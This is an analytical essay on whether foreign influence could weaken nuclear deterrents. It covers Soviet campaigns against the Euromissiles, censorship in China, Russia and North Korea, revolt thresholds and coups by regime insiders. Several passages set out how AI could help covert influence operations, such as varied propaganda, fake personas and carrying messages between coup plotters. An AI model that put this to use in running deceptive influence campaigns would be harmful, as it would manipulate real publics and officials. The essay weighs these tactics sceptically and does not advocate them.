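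The dispute did more damage inside the Social Democratic Party. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, who had helped bring about NATO's decision, lost the support of much of his party, and Becker-Schaum and colleagues think the missile debate contributed decisively to the end of his coalition in 1982. This helped Moscow little, because his successor, Kohl, deployed the missiles. The Social Democrats voted against deployment in 1983, when they were in opposition and could no longer prevent it. The KGB claimed credit for this vote in reports to the Soviet leadership, but Maddrell finds the claim implausible.

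The protests did have a later effect. In the second half of the 1980s, the West German government decided it could not face another public debate, this time about modernising short-range missiles. The Euromissiles were eliminated under a 1987 treaty that also required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20s, whereas the Soviet campaign had tried to get rid of the Euromissiles without giving up anything in return.

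### How much Moscow contributed

Those who think Soviet support mattered have good evidence of hidden organisation. Baron found that groups linked to the communists made up a majority of the peace movement's coordinating committee, although the West German communist party itself had no seat. Nehring and Ziemann discuss similar work by the historian Gerhard Wettig, who used Soviet archives to argue that Moscow gave the German Peace Union precise instructions.

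Nehring and Ziemann accept much of this evidence but think it explains little. The peace movement was already growing in the mid-1970s, partly out of protests by mostly conservative villagers against a nuclear power station at Wyhl. Protestant groups were campaigning against armaments before NATO made its decision. Almost 700 organisations supported the 1981 Bonn demonstration, and only a minority of them had ties to the communists. In surveys, 2.7 per cent of West German adults said they were active in the movement, which would be more than a million people.

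They also point out that East Germany had tried to undermine West German democracy since 1949, but earlier peace movements had kept their distance from communists. A constant effort can't explain why this changed. The argument is good but not conclusive, because the effort wasn't quite constant. In the late 1970s an East German official, Albert Norden, decided that the West German movement was among the weakest in Western Europe and needed help.

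A better test is how the activists acted when their aims diverged from Moscow's. The Dutch church peace council had campaigned only against NATO's weapons, but after the repression of the Solidarity trade union in Poland it demanded that Warsaw Pact countries dismantle theirs too. In 1982 it announced a joint platform with East German dissidents, and the Stasi started a campaign against it. In May 1983 Kelly and other Greens unfurled disarmament banners in the middle of East Berlin, and the police confiscated them.

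Moscow clearly didn't control these people. Baron agrees that the communists failed both in their immediate aim of stopping the missiles and in their long-term aim of separating Western Europe from the United States. His disagreement with Nehring and Ziemann is narrower than it looks. Secret organisers probably affected the wording of some joint demands, especially the Krefeld Appeal's omission of Soviet missiles, but there is much less reason to think they created the fear of nuclear war that made people sign.

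The evidence is limited because most of the HVA's own records no longer exist, the KGB routinely exaggerated its successes, and files about payments and meetings are little help in judging whether anyone changed their mind. Subject to those limits, Maddrell finds no adequate evidence that HVA influence operations changed West Germany's political course, with one possible exception. In April 1972 the HVA bribed a Christian Democratic member of parliament, Julius Steiner, to vote with the government of Willy Brandt, which survived a motion of no confidence by two votes. Brandt won an election that November, so his government might have recovered even if it had fallen.

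### Labour's promise to disarm

Britain was the only one of these countries whose own nuclear weapons were at issue. In its 1983 manifesto, the Labour Party promised to cancel the planned Trident submarines, refuse American cruise missiles and adopt a non-nuclear defence policy within one parliament. It wanted to include Polaris, Britain's existing submarine-launched missile, in disarmament negotiations. Labour politicians disagreed openly about what would happen to Polaris if the talks failed, and James Callaghan, the previous Labour prime minister, criticised the policy in the middle of the campaign.

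Labour's annual conference voted for unilateral nuclear disarmament in 1960 and reversed the decision a year later. It backed the policy again in 1980, and in 1982 a two-thirds majority made it part of the party's official programme. Michael Foot, who became leader in November 1980, had supported the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) since the 1950s. Trade unions cast about nine-tenths of the conference votes in large blocks, so a fairly small number of union leaders and activists could decide the policy of a party with millions of voters.

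There is no good evidence that Soviet money or forgeries produced Labour's policy, though an attacker would have found it attractive. Nehring and Ziemann think communists had much more influence on the peace movement in Britain than in West Germany. Their example is CND's refusal to seek contact with independent peace groups in Eastern Europe, which they attribute to communists and other traditional Marxists among its members. That influence helps explain whom CND talked to abroad, but not why Labour's conference voted as it did.

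Labour won 27.6 per cent of the vote in June 1983, its lowest share since 1918, and 209 of the 650 seats. Defence policy was only one of its problems. Margaret Thatcher had won the Falklands War a year earlier, and a group of senior Labour politicians had left to found a new party, partly over disarmament and partly over Europe. Polls at the time generally found more opposition to cruise missiles than support for giving up British nuclear weapons. Under Neil Kinnock, Labour fought the 1987 election on a non-nuclear policy too and lost again. It abandoned unilateral disarmament in 1989 after a policy review, and returned to power in 1997 promising to keep Trident.

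Labour's defeat looks more inevitable now than it did beforehand. The party led the Conservatives in the polls in late 1980, when unemployment was rising fast and the Labour conference had just voted for disarmament. Without the Falklands War and the party's split, Labour might have won on the economy and taken office committed to its nuclear policy. The cabinet would then have had to decide whether to carry it out, with several of its likely members opposed.

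### What AI would change

Soviet propagandists sent much the same message everywhere. CIA analysts concluded that the campaign against the neutron bomb had a single organiser partly because the same themes kept appearing. AI agents that vary their wording would make that clue much weaker today.

AI could also suit the argument to the audience. Nehring and Ziemann found that West German protesters had different motives. Some trade unionists thought the arms race wasted money that poor countries needed, many Christians objected to violence on principle, and the women's peace movement blamed a masculine style of politics. To reach each audience, a Soviet front group needed members who understood it and whom it would trust. An attacker with good AI could write for all of them, but would still have to earn their trust.

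The difficulty of finding suitable helpers also limited the Soviet campaigns. The Stasi's senior officer in The Hague complained in 1988 that his Dutch contacts were too left-wing and that attempts to find others had mostly failed. AI personas with no communist connections could join a discussion. They would be less useful for the practical work behind the Krefeld Appeal, because a person still has to do tasks such as signing for a hall.

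AI might help an attacker as much by improving feedback as by making propaganda cheaper to write. An attacker that used AI to track public opinion each week could drop arguments that weren't working. But officials who want good news could still misuse the results, as the KGB did. Maddrell thinks the KGB's inflated reports encouraged Soviet leaders' delusions about world politics.

None of this would have solved the main Soviet problem in 1983, which was that too few West Germans cared more about the missiles than about jobs and prices to form a majority. The campaign already had plenty of material, and voters had heard the case against the missiles for four years from churches, newspapers and their own members of parliament. To solve that problem, AI would have to change voters' minds, as it does in persuasion experiments, or help a party that was going to win for other reasons.

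Knowing the target well wasn't enough either. Code and Dagger's *Traitors Are Bad, Propaganda Is Worse* repeats a second-hand account of a Soviet arms negotiator telling Americans that Moscow had some chance of influencing their decisions because they discussed them so openly, while the Americans knew too little about Soviet decisions to do the same. The remark also fits West Germany, where the HVA had agents inside the Social Democratic Party and the date of the missile vote was public, but the Soviets still lost that vote.

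The damage that exposure would do to an AI campaign is harder to estimate. In the early 1980s many West Germans already suspected that communists were involved in the peace movement, but the protests kept growing. Firm proof came only after East Germany collapsed. If newspapers had reported Weber's hall booking and the Stasi's payments in 1982, some churches might have left the coalition, or they might have continued without the communists.

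An attacker could also lose control of the people it had helped to mobilise. Someone who sincerely opposes nuclear weapons has good reason to oppose the attacker's weapons as well, as the Dutch churches did. Fake personas would keep repeating the attacker's message, but they can't vote, and the real voters they recruited could come to see the attacker as the enemy.

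## Reaching the public in closed regimes

The Soviet campaigns in West Germany depended on independent newspapers, churches free to organise, legal demonstrations and an opposition in parliament. China, Russia and North Korea have little or none of this. A foreign power trying to turn the public against one of these governments would have to get past the censors and then persuade people to risk prison by acting. Even a successful revolt would leave the deterrent in place unless the new rulers gave up the nuclear weapons or became unwilling to use them.

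### Censorship in 2026

China's Great Firewall blocks most large foreign platforms and many foreign news sites, and Chinese platforms delete political posts themselves. People usually get around the firewall with a VPN, which sends encrypted traffic through a server abroad, but fewer seem to manage this than outsiders assumed. HRIC (2026), the June bulletin of the advocacy group Human Rights in China, discusses leaked network records from Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live. Traffic outside China averaged about 4 per cent of the total there. One analysis of the leak puts VPN use at a few per cent of the population, far below the often-quoted 30 per cent. But Xinjiang is the most heavily surveilled part of the country, so VPN use may be higher in places like Shanghai, where people have less to fear.

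Some banned material reaches people. A YouTube programme about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, by the former state television journalist Chai Jing, drew nearly half a million views in three days. According to HRIC, many young Chinese viewers said they hadn't known that workers, nurses and even soldiers had sided with the students. But even if each view came from a different person, half a million people would be about one in 2,800 of China's population, and some viewers surely lived abroad.

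Chinese chatbots follow the censors' rules too. DeepSeek declined to discuss the Tiananmen massacre. ByteDance's Doubao would not explain the English phrase "It's my duty", which comes from a BBC clip of a student cycling to Tiananmen Square in 1989. Foreign companies must meet the same standard. Apple's AI features were still unavailable in mainland China in June 2026 because they had not passed safety checks covering 31 categories of risk, the first of which is incitement to subvert state power.

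Russia left its internet fairly open for years and is now closing it quickly. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, Freedom House's annual survey, describes the main steps. In September 2025 the government drew up a list of approved services that should keep working during shutdowns, including state media and a state-owned messenger called Max. A February 2026 law allowed the security service, the FSB, to shut down the internet on a presidential decree, so Vladimir Putin can now order a shutdown for any reason. Moscow lost mobile internet for 19 days in March. During the Victory Day shutdowns in May, users reported that even the approved sites failed. The authorities have also reportedly told internet providers to bar people who use VPNs.

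Most North Koreans cannot reach the global internet. They can use a domestic network of approved sites, and legal radios and televisions receive only official channels. A law passed in 2020 allows the death penalty for distributing large amounts of South Korean films or music. Foreign programmes still arrive on smuggled memory cards and by radio, although the United States and South Korea both cut their broadcasts sharply in 2025.

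American companies have added another barrier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in any of the three countries. Some Chinese and Russians use them anyway through VPNs, and Russians can also use Chinese models. But an attacker based in the United States could not count on influencing an assistant that most of the public already uses, which looked like the most promising way to reach voters in a democracy. The attacker would struggle to get people to talk to its AI at all, however persuasive it was.

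### What citizens know about one another

Censorship hides facts about the government, but it also hides citizens' opinions from one another. In *Information Attacks on Democracies*, Farrell and Schneier (2018) build a theory on this to explain why the same propaganda techniques stabilize the Russian government and destabilize the American one.

They distinguish two kinds of political knowledge. Common knowledge is what nearly everyone in a society accepts, such as who the rulers are and how they got there. Contested knowledge is what people disagree about, such as how high taxes should be.

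A democracy needs its citizens to agree on how elections work, whether votes count, and what the main parties stand for. It can leave almost everything else open to argument, including who will govern next. An autocracy needs everyone to know who is in charge and to expect that to continue, but it benefits when people can't tell which other political groups exist, how many people support them, or whether they could work together. A Russian who suspects that half the opposition parties are Kremlin puppets has little reason to join any of them.

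An attacker can harm a democracy by making people doubt things they used to agree on, for instance by flooding public debate with invented voices and rumours of fraud. *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* argues that autocracies are not vulnerable to flooding in the same way. Reliable public information is more dangerous to an autocrat, especially information about how many people want him gone. Before the Arab Spring, the Tunisian government made everyone support it in public, so its opponents could not tell how numerous they were. But it paid too little attention to Facebook, where they found this out. Once the first protest had begun, they quickly organised mass demonstrations.

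If this is right, AI helps an attacker more against a democracy than against an autocracy, because it makes large volumes of text and fake people very easy to produce but does much less to make a stranger credible. If Russians noticed a thousand invented dissidents on a Russian social network, the fakes might even help the Kremlin by reinforcing the belief that no voice online is real.

In a later article, *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Disinformation Attacks*, Farrell and Schneier call their first account of the theory "necessarily limited". The asymmetry is also less clear-cut than it looks. Autocracies depend on agreement about who is in charge, so a believable rumour that the ruler was dying might do real damage. When Kim Jong Un disappeared from public view for about three weeks in April 2020, foreign media reported that he was gravely ill or dead. The reports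 had no visible effect in Pyongyang, but few North Koreans could have heard them.

Confusion in a democracy would not usually affect its nuclear weapons either. The exception would be a dispute over who had won the presidency, because officers might have to decide whose launch order was lawful. A rival might see the dispute as its best chance to make demands. But the country would still have its weapons, and the rival could not be sure the officers would hesitate.

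### An experiment with uncensored internet

A field experiment provides evidence on what Chinese citizens would do if an attacker managed to open the Great Firewall. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Chen and Yang gave Beijing university students free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months.

They recruited about 1,800 students. Of these, 331 already paid for tools to get round the firewall, so the researchers followed them only for comparison. They assigned the rest at random to four groups, with the sizes given in Chen and Yang's 2018 draft:

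| Treatment | Students |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 185 |
| Encouragement to read foreign news, without access | 328 |
| Access only | 313 |
| Access and encouragement | 650 |

Students given access received a fast, reliable VPN account worth $25 a month. The encouragement lasted four months. Students first received newsletters introducing blocked foreign news sites, then took four short quizzes. Each quiz paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition.

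Without encouragement, nearly half of the students in China who were given a free tool to bypass censorship never used it, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked news sites. Encouragement, which included payments, raised time on the *New York Times* site from nearly zero to 5.6 minutes a week, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped, and about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid for access when the free period ended.

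Chen and Yang doubt that fear was the main reason for the students' lack of interest. A few dollars would hardly persuade a frightened student to read banned news. The students also knew that the service logged their browsing, yet 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women who took part used it to look at pornography. Chen and Yang think the students underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. Those who tried it came to trust it more and became willing to pay for it.

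Reading it changed the students' opinions a good deal. They trusted the Chinese government 21 per cent less than unexposed students did, and they were more pessimistic about the economy. They were no more likely to protest, but they were 64 per cent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. An attacker who informed ambitious young Chinese people about their government might therefore increase emigration, which could suit the party well enough.

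News of censored events didn't spread far among students. When a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Using these results in a simple model, Chen and Yang estimate that censorship would survive even if many more students got access to foreign news without encouragement to read it. The model also suggests that if every student got both access and encouragement, enough would read foreign news to inform the whole student population.

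An AI system that suggested interesting articles to each person might supply that encouragement far more cheaply than quizzes. However, the model assumes that the government doesn't react, and the government has made VPNs much harder to use since the experiment ended in 2017. The participants were also students, and enforcement was fairly light at the time, so they were probably easier to reach than most people in the country.

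### Concealed opposition and sudden revolt

At the start of the experiment, 68.9 per cent of the students asked directly said they did not trust China's central government. A survey method that hid individual answers gave almost the same figure, 69.7 per cent, so the students don't seem to have been hiding their views from the researchers. If they were typical, most students on Beijing's campuses privately distrusted the government and did nothing about it. It is not clear that better arguments against the party would have led them to act.

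Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains how such a situation can last for decades and then end in a few weeks. One person's public support makes almost no difference to who rules, so each person weighs the punishment they would personally face for opposing the government against the discomfort of pretending to support it. The punishment falls as the opposition appears to grow. People who hate the government most will speak out early, and others will wait until many people have done so.

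Imagine ten people in a town square, each of whom will protest once a certain number of others are already protesting. Their thresholds are

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first person needs nobody else and starts shouting. Everyone else needs at least two protesters, so nobody joins and the police take one man away. Now suppose that one of the two people with a threshold of 2 has a bad week and will join after just one:

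0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first protester brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and soon all ten are protesting. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5. No opinion poll would detect such a small change, even if people answered honestly.

The example shows why revolutions surprise even well-informed people. In September 1977, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, 16 months before he fled. In spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini privately told his associates that the Shah would survive. According to Kuran, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a new place of exile for him that December, because his permission to stay in France would expire the following spring. Kuran later applied the same theory to the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), and predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise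 the world.

A small event may bring down a government that looks unshakeable, which is somewhat encouraging for an attacker. But the attacker cannot tell which government or which event, so it cannot count on a revolt happening before it loses its lead in AI.

It is also unclear whether persuading people one at a time would help much. A private conversation with an AI may lower one person's threshold without anyone else knowing. People who see a public act, by contrast, know that others can see it too. *World Report 2026; China* (2026), by Human Rights Watch, describes one example from August 2025, when an activist who had left the country remotely projected a pro-democracy message from a hotel room onto a high-rise in Chongqing. Chinese censors appear to understand the difference, since Chen and Yang cite research showing that censors prioritize deleting posts about collective action.

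An attacker might try to make the opposition look larger by inventing its first members online. This is harder in China, which has required real names for internet services since at least 2012. Invented members also cannot attend a protest, so citizens who turned up because of them would find a smaller crowd than they expected, with police present, and would be slower to protest again.

### AI as an aid to control at home

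The same example shows how AI could help a government. If the police had detained the person with a threshold of 4 before the second protest, the protest would have stopped growing at four of the remaining nine people. The police would have needed to know whom to detain, and some Chinese firms are trying to work that out. HRIC reports that Geedge Networks, the company behind the leaked Xinjiang records, is developing AI to predict who might become a dissident before they do anything public.

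Kuran's theory assumes that the government is as ignorant of people's private opinions as everyone else. This assumption may not hold much longer. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a neighbour, and a government with access to the logs of domestic chatbots could learn who was unhappy and how unhappy. A foreign power could not see these logs unless it broke into the system. The information would therefore mostly help the regime, as long as its officials used it well and were willing to report bad news.

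The strongest current example of AI-aided control is in Xinjiang, where the authorities combine biometric records, phone tracking and automated risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population. But Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, doubt that such systems have made the Communist Party secure elsewhere in China. The China Dissent Monitor has recorded more protests even as surveillance has increased. Most are about unpaid wages, seized land or pollution, which censorship doesn't fix. Carrozza and colleagues add that constant monitoring may reduce trust in the government.

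The rising count of protests is weaker evidence than it seems, because better monitoring could explain part of the rise and nobody knows how many protests there would have been without the cameras. Strikes over wages also seldom threaten the party. The "white paper" movement of November 2022 was more serious, because anger about COVID lockdowns grew into open criticism of the central leadership in several cities, despite heavy censorship. Surveillance didn't prevent the movement, though it probably helped the police find participants afterwards.

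Democracies use some of the same technology. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including American licence-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and the platform that China uses in Xinjiang. They found that similar features enable authoritarian practices in both kinds of regime, such as weak rules against misuse and officials who ignored the safeguards, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between regimes. They compared how the systems were designed and run, not their scale or effects, so the findings don't imply that a van in London is as dangerous as the Xinjiang platform. The findings do suggest that regime type is a poor guide to what a government could do with AI. Carrozza and colleagues reach a similar view and worry most about countries partway between democracy and autocracy,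 which can now buy surveillance tools that China took decades to build.

A government that is ready to kill people may not need any of this. Protests over the economy spread across Iran in January 2026. Vesteinsson reports that the authorities shut off almost all internet access for 20 days, imprisoned around 50,000 people and killed thousands, with some estimates as high as 30,000. The regime was still in power when the United States and Israel attacked the following month. But the government of Bangladesh also cut off the internet during the 2024 uprising, and its leader, Sheikh Hasina, still lost power. A key question in such cases is whether the security forces will keep shooting, which depends more on the elite than on the public.

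### From unrest to the end of a deterrent

If a foreign campaign brought millions of people into the streets of a closed nuclear state, the ruler could repress the protests, as Iran has done, and keep control of the weapons. He would then have good reason to suspect foreigners. Concessions might not affect the weapons either. China dropped most of its Covid lockdown rules within two weeks of the white paper protests. The party may have been about to do so anyway, but it gave the protesters roughly what they had asked for and conceded nothing else.

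If the ruler falls, his successor would probably keep the country's nuclear weapons. Geddes and colleagues found that the fall of an autocrat seldom leads to democracy, so the successor would probably be another autocrat. Kuran adds that revolutionary governments also repress their opponents, because they remember how quickly support for the last regime collapsed. Leaders who fear the same collapse are unlikely to give up their best protection against foreign attack. Elected leaders would also have reasons to keep it. Russia's first elected president, Boris Yeltsin, was on good terms with Washington and agreed to large cuts in strategic weapons, but he never proposed giving them all up.

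The break-up of a state is a better precedent for an attacker. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, and by the end of 1996 they had sent all the warheads to Russia. The three countries were new and poor and wanted foreign recognition and aid, and Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. But the warheads went to the one successor state with a working deterrent, so the West still faced a nuclear-armed Russia. Russia also promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and later broke that promise, which would make other states less willing to accept a similar bargain.

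Some historians suspect that South Africa's white minority government, which was about to lose power, dismantled its nuclear bombs so that the African National Congress would not inherit them. A Chinese or Russian leadership that expected to lose power might conceivably do the same. But South Africa had only a handful of bombs and faced a shrinking foreign threat, whereas China and Russia have far larger arsenals and would still face the United States.

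An attacker might not want a nuclear-armed rival to collapse. In August 1991 President George H. W. Bush told the Ukrainian parliament that Americans would not support "suicidal nationalism", partly because his administration feared losing track of who controlled Soviet warheads. Later that year Congress began paying to help secure and dismantle those warheads. A state far ahead in AI would have the same worry, since warheads that no government controlled might end up with someone who could not be deterred.

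## Winning over or splitting the governing elite

A dictator can survive mass protests as long as his security forces obey him, and their obedience depends on a fairly small number of officers and officials. A foreign power could try to win over these officers and officials directly, without getting anything past the censors. Their equivalents in a democracy are ministers, legislators, party donors and senior officers, who are much easier to meet, but most of them have less power.

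### Why a small coalition is cheap to pay and afraid to defect

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors developed selectorate theory to explain how leaders keep their supporters loyal. A leader needs the support of a *winning coalition*, which comes from the *selectorate*, everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. In a democracy, the selectorate is the voters and the winning coalition is about half of them. In a communist state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition its central committee, which in China has about 200 full members in a party of 100 million.

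*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* argues that leaders with large coalitions have to concentrate on effective public policy, while leaders with small ones give private rewards to their supporters. A ruler with $1 billion a year to spend on a coalition of 100 people can give each of them $10 million. A president with the same budget who needs 30 million voters could give each of them only $33, and would do better to spend the money on hospitals.

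Members of a small coalition also fear losing their places. Suppose the ruler drew his 100 supporters from a selectorate of 10,000, and any successor would choose a new 100 at random. A supporter who helped overthrow him would have a 1 per cent chance of a place under the successor, so his expected income would fall from $10 million to $100,000. The ruler can therefore pay his supporters less than $10 million, keep the rest, and still rely on them. A democratic voter who changes sides risks very little by comparison.

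Winning over a small ruling coalition costs a foreign power a lot per member but little in total. The foreign power could probably find $1 billion, and a state with a long lead in AI could find much more. Guaranteeing each defector a place under the next ruler would be harder, because that ruler could break the promise once in power.

Real successors do not choose their officials at random. A new Russian president could not put just any loyal party member in charge of the missile forces, and a general whose troops had seized the Kremlin would expect a senior post. Insiders' fear of losing their positions also varies between types of autocracy. In a personalist regime, most insiders owe their positions to one man and may lose them when he falls. Insiders in a party regime have less to fear from removing a leader, because their careers can continue under the next general secretary, as most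 Soviet officials' did after Nikita Khrushchev lost power in 1964.

### How often insiders remove dictators

Insiders overthrow dictators much more often than crowds do. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, studied authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by means other than a natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. He could establish what happened to 303 of them:

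| How they lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every forced removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers take part. His count doesn't include failed plots or dictators who died peacefully in office, so it can't show how likely a particular ruler is to be overthrown.

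It also combines two kinds of dictator. In what Svolik calls a contested autocracy, the ruler's allies can still credibly threaten to replace him, which limits how much power he takes from them. An established autocrat has taken so much power that his allies can no longer make that threat credibly. When established autocrats lose power, their inner circle is usually not the cause. Foreign troops removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke.

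Kim Jong Un and Vladimir Putin look like established autocrats, and Xi Jinping increasingly does too. The 68 per cent figure therefore probably exaggerates the danger that today's nuclear-armed dictators face from their colleagues. It is a better guide to the danger facing a successor who has not yet consolidated power.

Insiders have taken power in nuclear-armed states several times. Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed Khrushchev, Chinese leaders arrested Mao Zedong's widow and her faction a month after his death in 1976, and General Pervez Musharraf overthrew an elected Pakistani prime minister in 1999. In every case the new rulers kept the nuclear weapons. These precedents are imperfect because no foreign sponsor was asking the new rulers to disarm, but they suggest that officers and officials who want to run a country usually want its arsenal too.

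A split elite might still briefly put a state's nuclear deterrent in doubt. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and cut his communications, so he could not use his nuclear briefcase. The defence minister, who controlled another briefcase, was one of the plotters. The coup collapsed after three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament. A rival trying to exploit the coup would have had to make its demands within those three days, without knowing who would answer them or how frightened those people were.

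### American attempts at covert regime change

The best data on foreign efforts to replace governments come from Lindsey O'Rourke's book *Covert Regime Change*, discussed in Rovner, Grauer and colleagues' *Roundtable 13-3* (2021). O'Rourke found that the United States made 64 covert and six overt attempts between 1947 and 1989. American methods included assassination, support for coups, aid to dissident groups and secret help for election candidates.

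About 39 per cent of the covert attempts replaced the targeted leaders. Rovner and colleagues report that the United States was most likely to succeed against weak democratic allies. This is some evidence that open political systems are easier to manipulate, but American officials also had more contacts in allied countries and often only had to help a party that was already popular. They had no such advantages in Albania, where they tried and failed to overthrow a communist government.

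Very few of the targets had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had them from 1949 and China from 1964, and American covert programmes brought down neither government. The United States supported nationalist insurgents in Soviet Ukraine and guerrillas in Tibet, both far from the people who could have replaced the leadership. The overall success rate is therefore a poor guide to the chance of success against a nuclear-armed great power, which was presumably much lower.

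Even successful operations rarely changed the target's behaviour, and Grauer, one of the reviewers, calls the operations "exceptionally poor bets". Over the following decade, governments that the United States had helped to install were as likely to get into a militarised dispute with it as countries it had left alone. The installed governments did not vote with it more often at the United Nations or increase their trade with it. When an attempt failed, the surviving government was considerably more likely to come into conflict with the United States.

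Grauer also asks why a new leader should behave differently when his country has the same neighbours and enemies. A general who replaced Putin would still face a stronger NATO across the border. He might end a war or reopen trade, but he would have much the same reasons as Putin to keep a nuclear deterrent.

Downes and O'Rourke (2016) also found in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* that imposing a new regime damages relations with the target more often than it improves them. One reason, Downes explains in *Catastrophic Success*, is that an imposed leader has to satisfy both a foreign patron and a domestic audience, which usually want different things. According to Good Authority's *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran*, this is hardest for dictators because they often have little support at home and depend heavily on the patron. If they break with the patron, it may try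 to remove them too.

Nuclear disarmament would be an extreme case of this problem, because the new ruler's own generals would object. A patron whose role was still secret could pressure him by threatening to reveal it, which the patron of an openly imposed leader can't do. But the covert operations O'Rourke studied should have created many such secrets, and on average they didn't produce friendlier governments. The new ruler would also know that the patron had reason not to expose him, since doing so might bring back the old regime.

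### The choice an insider faces

Whether someone joins a plot depends partly on what he would lose. Take a general whose present position is worth 10 to him, in arbitrary units. A successful plot would add 20, leaving him with 30. A failed one would leave him at −100, with his family ruined and himself in prison or dead. If p is the chance of success, joining is better than staying loyal when

30p − 100(1 − p) > 10

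The plot's chance of success, p, must be above about 85 per cent, and few real plots look that promising. If a foreign power adds enough money and protection to raise the general's gain from 20 to 80, the required chance falls to about 58 per cent, but someone still has to persuade him that the plot is that likely to succeed.

Other changes can have a similar effect:

| Situation | Chance of success needed |
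|---|---|
| Gain of 20 | 85% |
| Gain of 80 | 58% |
| Gain of 20, but failure leaves him at −40 because he can escape abroad | 71% |
| Gain of 20, but a 30% chance that the ruler will purge him anyway | 59% |

In the last row, being purged is as bad for the general as a failed plot, and a successful plot removes the danger of a purge. A frightened ruler can therefore make a plot nearly as attractive as a generous foreign sponsor can.

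The calculation leaves out the option of waiting. In June 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group, seized a Russian army headquarters in Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow. No senior commander publicly joined him, but few units tried hard to stop him. Officers who waited could expect to keep their jobs if he failed and perhaps to join him if he succeeded. He turned back the same day and died in a plane crash two months later. A sponsor would have to make joining early worth more than joining late, because a plot can't start if everyone waits for others to join first.

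Western governments partly tested elite splitting in 2022, when they froze the assets of rich Russians after the invasion of Ukraine. Very few of those Russians broke with Putin. The banker Oleg Tinkov condemned the war and soon sold his stake in the bank he had founded, for what he called a small fraction of its value. Britain had sanctioned him and did not lift the sanctions until July 2023. For most of the others, public opposition meant a large loss in Russia and no prompt reward in the West. The sanctions were also intended as punishment, and many of the businessmen had no say over the army, so a more selective campaign aimed at officers might have done better.

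### Where AI might help a plot

Conspirators need to find people who are discontented enough to join and won't report them. AI could help a foreign intelligence service compare what it knows about thousands of officials, including their careers, debts and quarrels, and estimate who is most likely to listen. This matters because the risk of betrayal grows with each approach. If ten officers each have a 10 per cent chance of reporting an approach, the chance that nobody does is

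0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If better selection reduced each officer's chance of reporting the plot to 2 per cent, the plot's chance of staying secret would rise to about 82 per cent. Its chance of success would be lower than that. This could be enough at the higher gain of 80, but not at the original gain of 20.

AI might also help officers coordinate. Each officer's chance of success depends on whether the others act at the same time, and rulers try to prevent them from discussing their plans. A foreign service could use AI to carry messages between officers who never meet, adjust the plan as circumstances change, and tell each officer how many others have agreed. If the officers believed that number, it could make them much more confident.

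An officer who is approached has good reason to refuse, because he cannot easily tell a foreign service from his own country's security police, who may be testing his loyalty. If he thinks there is a 45 per cent chance of a trap, his chance of success is only 55 per cent, even if a real plot would be certain to work. That is below the threshold of 58 per cent, so he would refuse the gain of 80. A ruler with competent AI of his own could run such tests cheaply and often. Even a perfect message from the attacker's AI might fail, because a well-made trap would look the same.

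Someone the officer already trusts could be more convincing, perhaps an old classmate whom the foreign service has recruited. But recruiting the classmate carries the same risks. Persuasion experiments provide little guidance here because their participants did not risk prison by agreeing with the chatbot.

Foreign intelligence services can benefit from co-opting elites without planning a coup. Current and former American officials told *Foreign Policy* in 2020 that the CIA had secretly paid "promotion fees" for its Chinese informants, the bribes they needed to rise in the bureaucracy. This was a cheap way to place people near power because promotions were already for sale. China broke up much of the network between about 2010 and 2012 and reportedly killed at least a dozen sources. The informants provided information, but there is no public evidence that they changed Chinese policy. Someone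 who sells documents may be unwilling to argue openly for a policy if doing so would draw attention to him.

### Coup-proofing and the Chinese purges

Rulers try to make it hard for insiders to combine against them, which political scientists call coup-proofing. They create security services that watch one another, rotate officers before they can build a following, and remove people who become too powerful. In 2016 Putin set up a National Guard that reports to him and put his former bodyguard in charge. A plotter in the Russian army would therefore have to deal with the National Guard as well as the FSB, which has its own officers inside the army.

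A harsher example is North Korea, where Kim Jong Un had his uncle by marriage, Jang Song Thaek, executed in December 2013 on charges that included plotting a coup and selling natural resources too cheaply. Jang managed much of the country's trade with China and was probably the senior official Beijing knew best. China was by far North Korea's most important economic partner, but it could not protect him. It is uncertain whether Jang was really plotting anything, but other officials learned from his execution that close foreign connections could be fatal.

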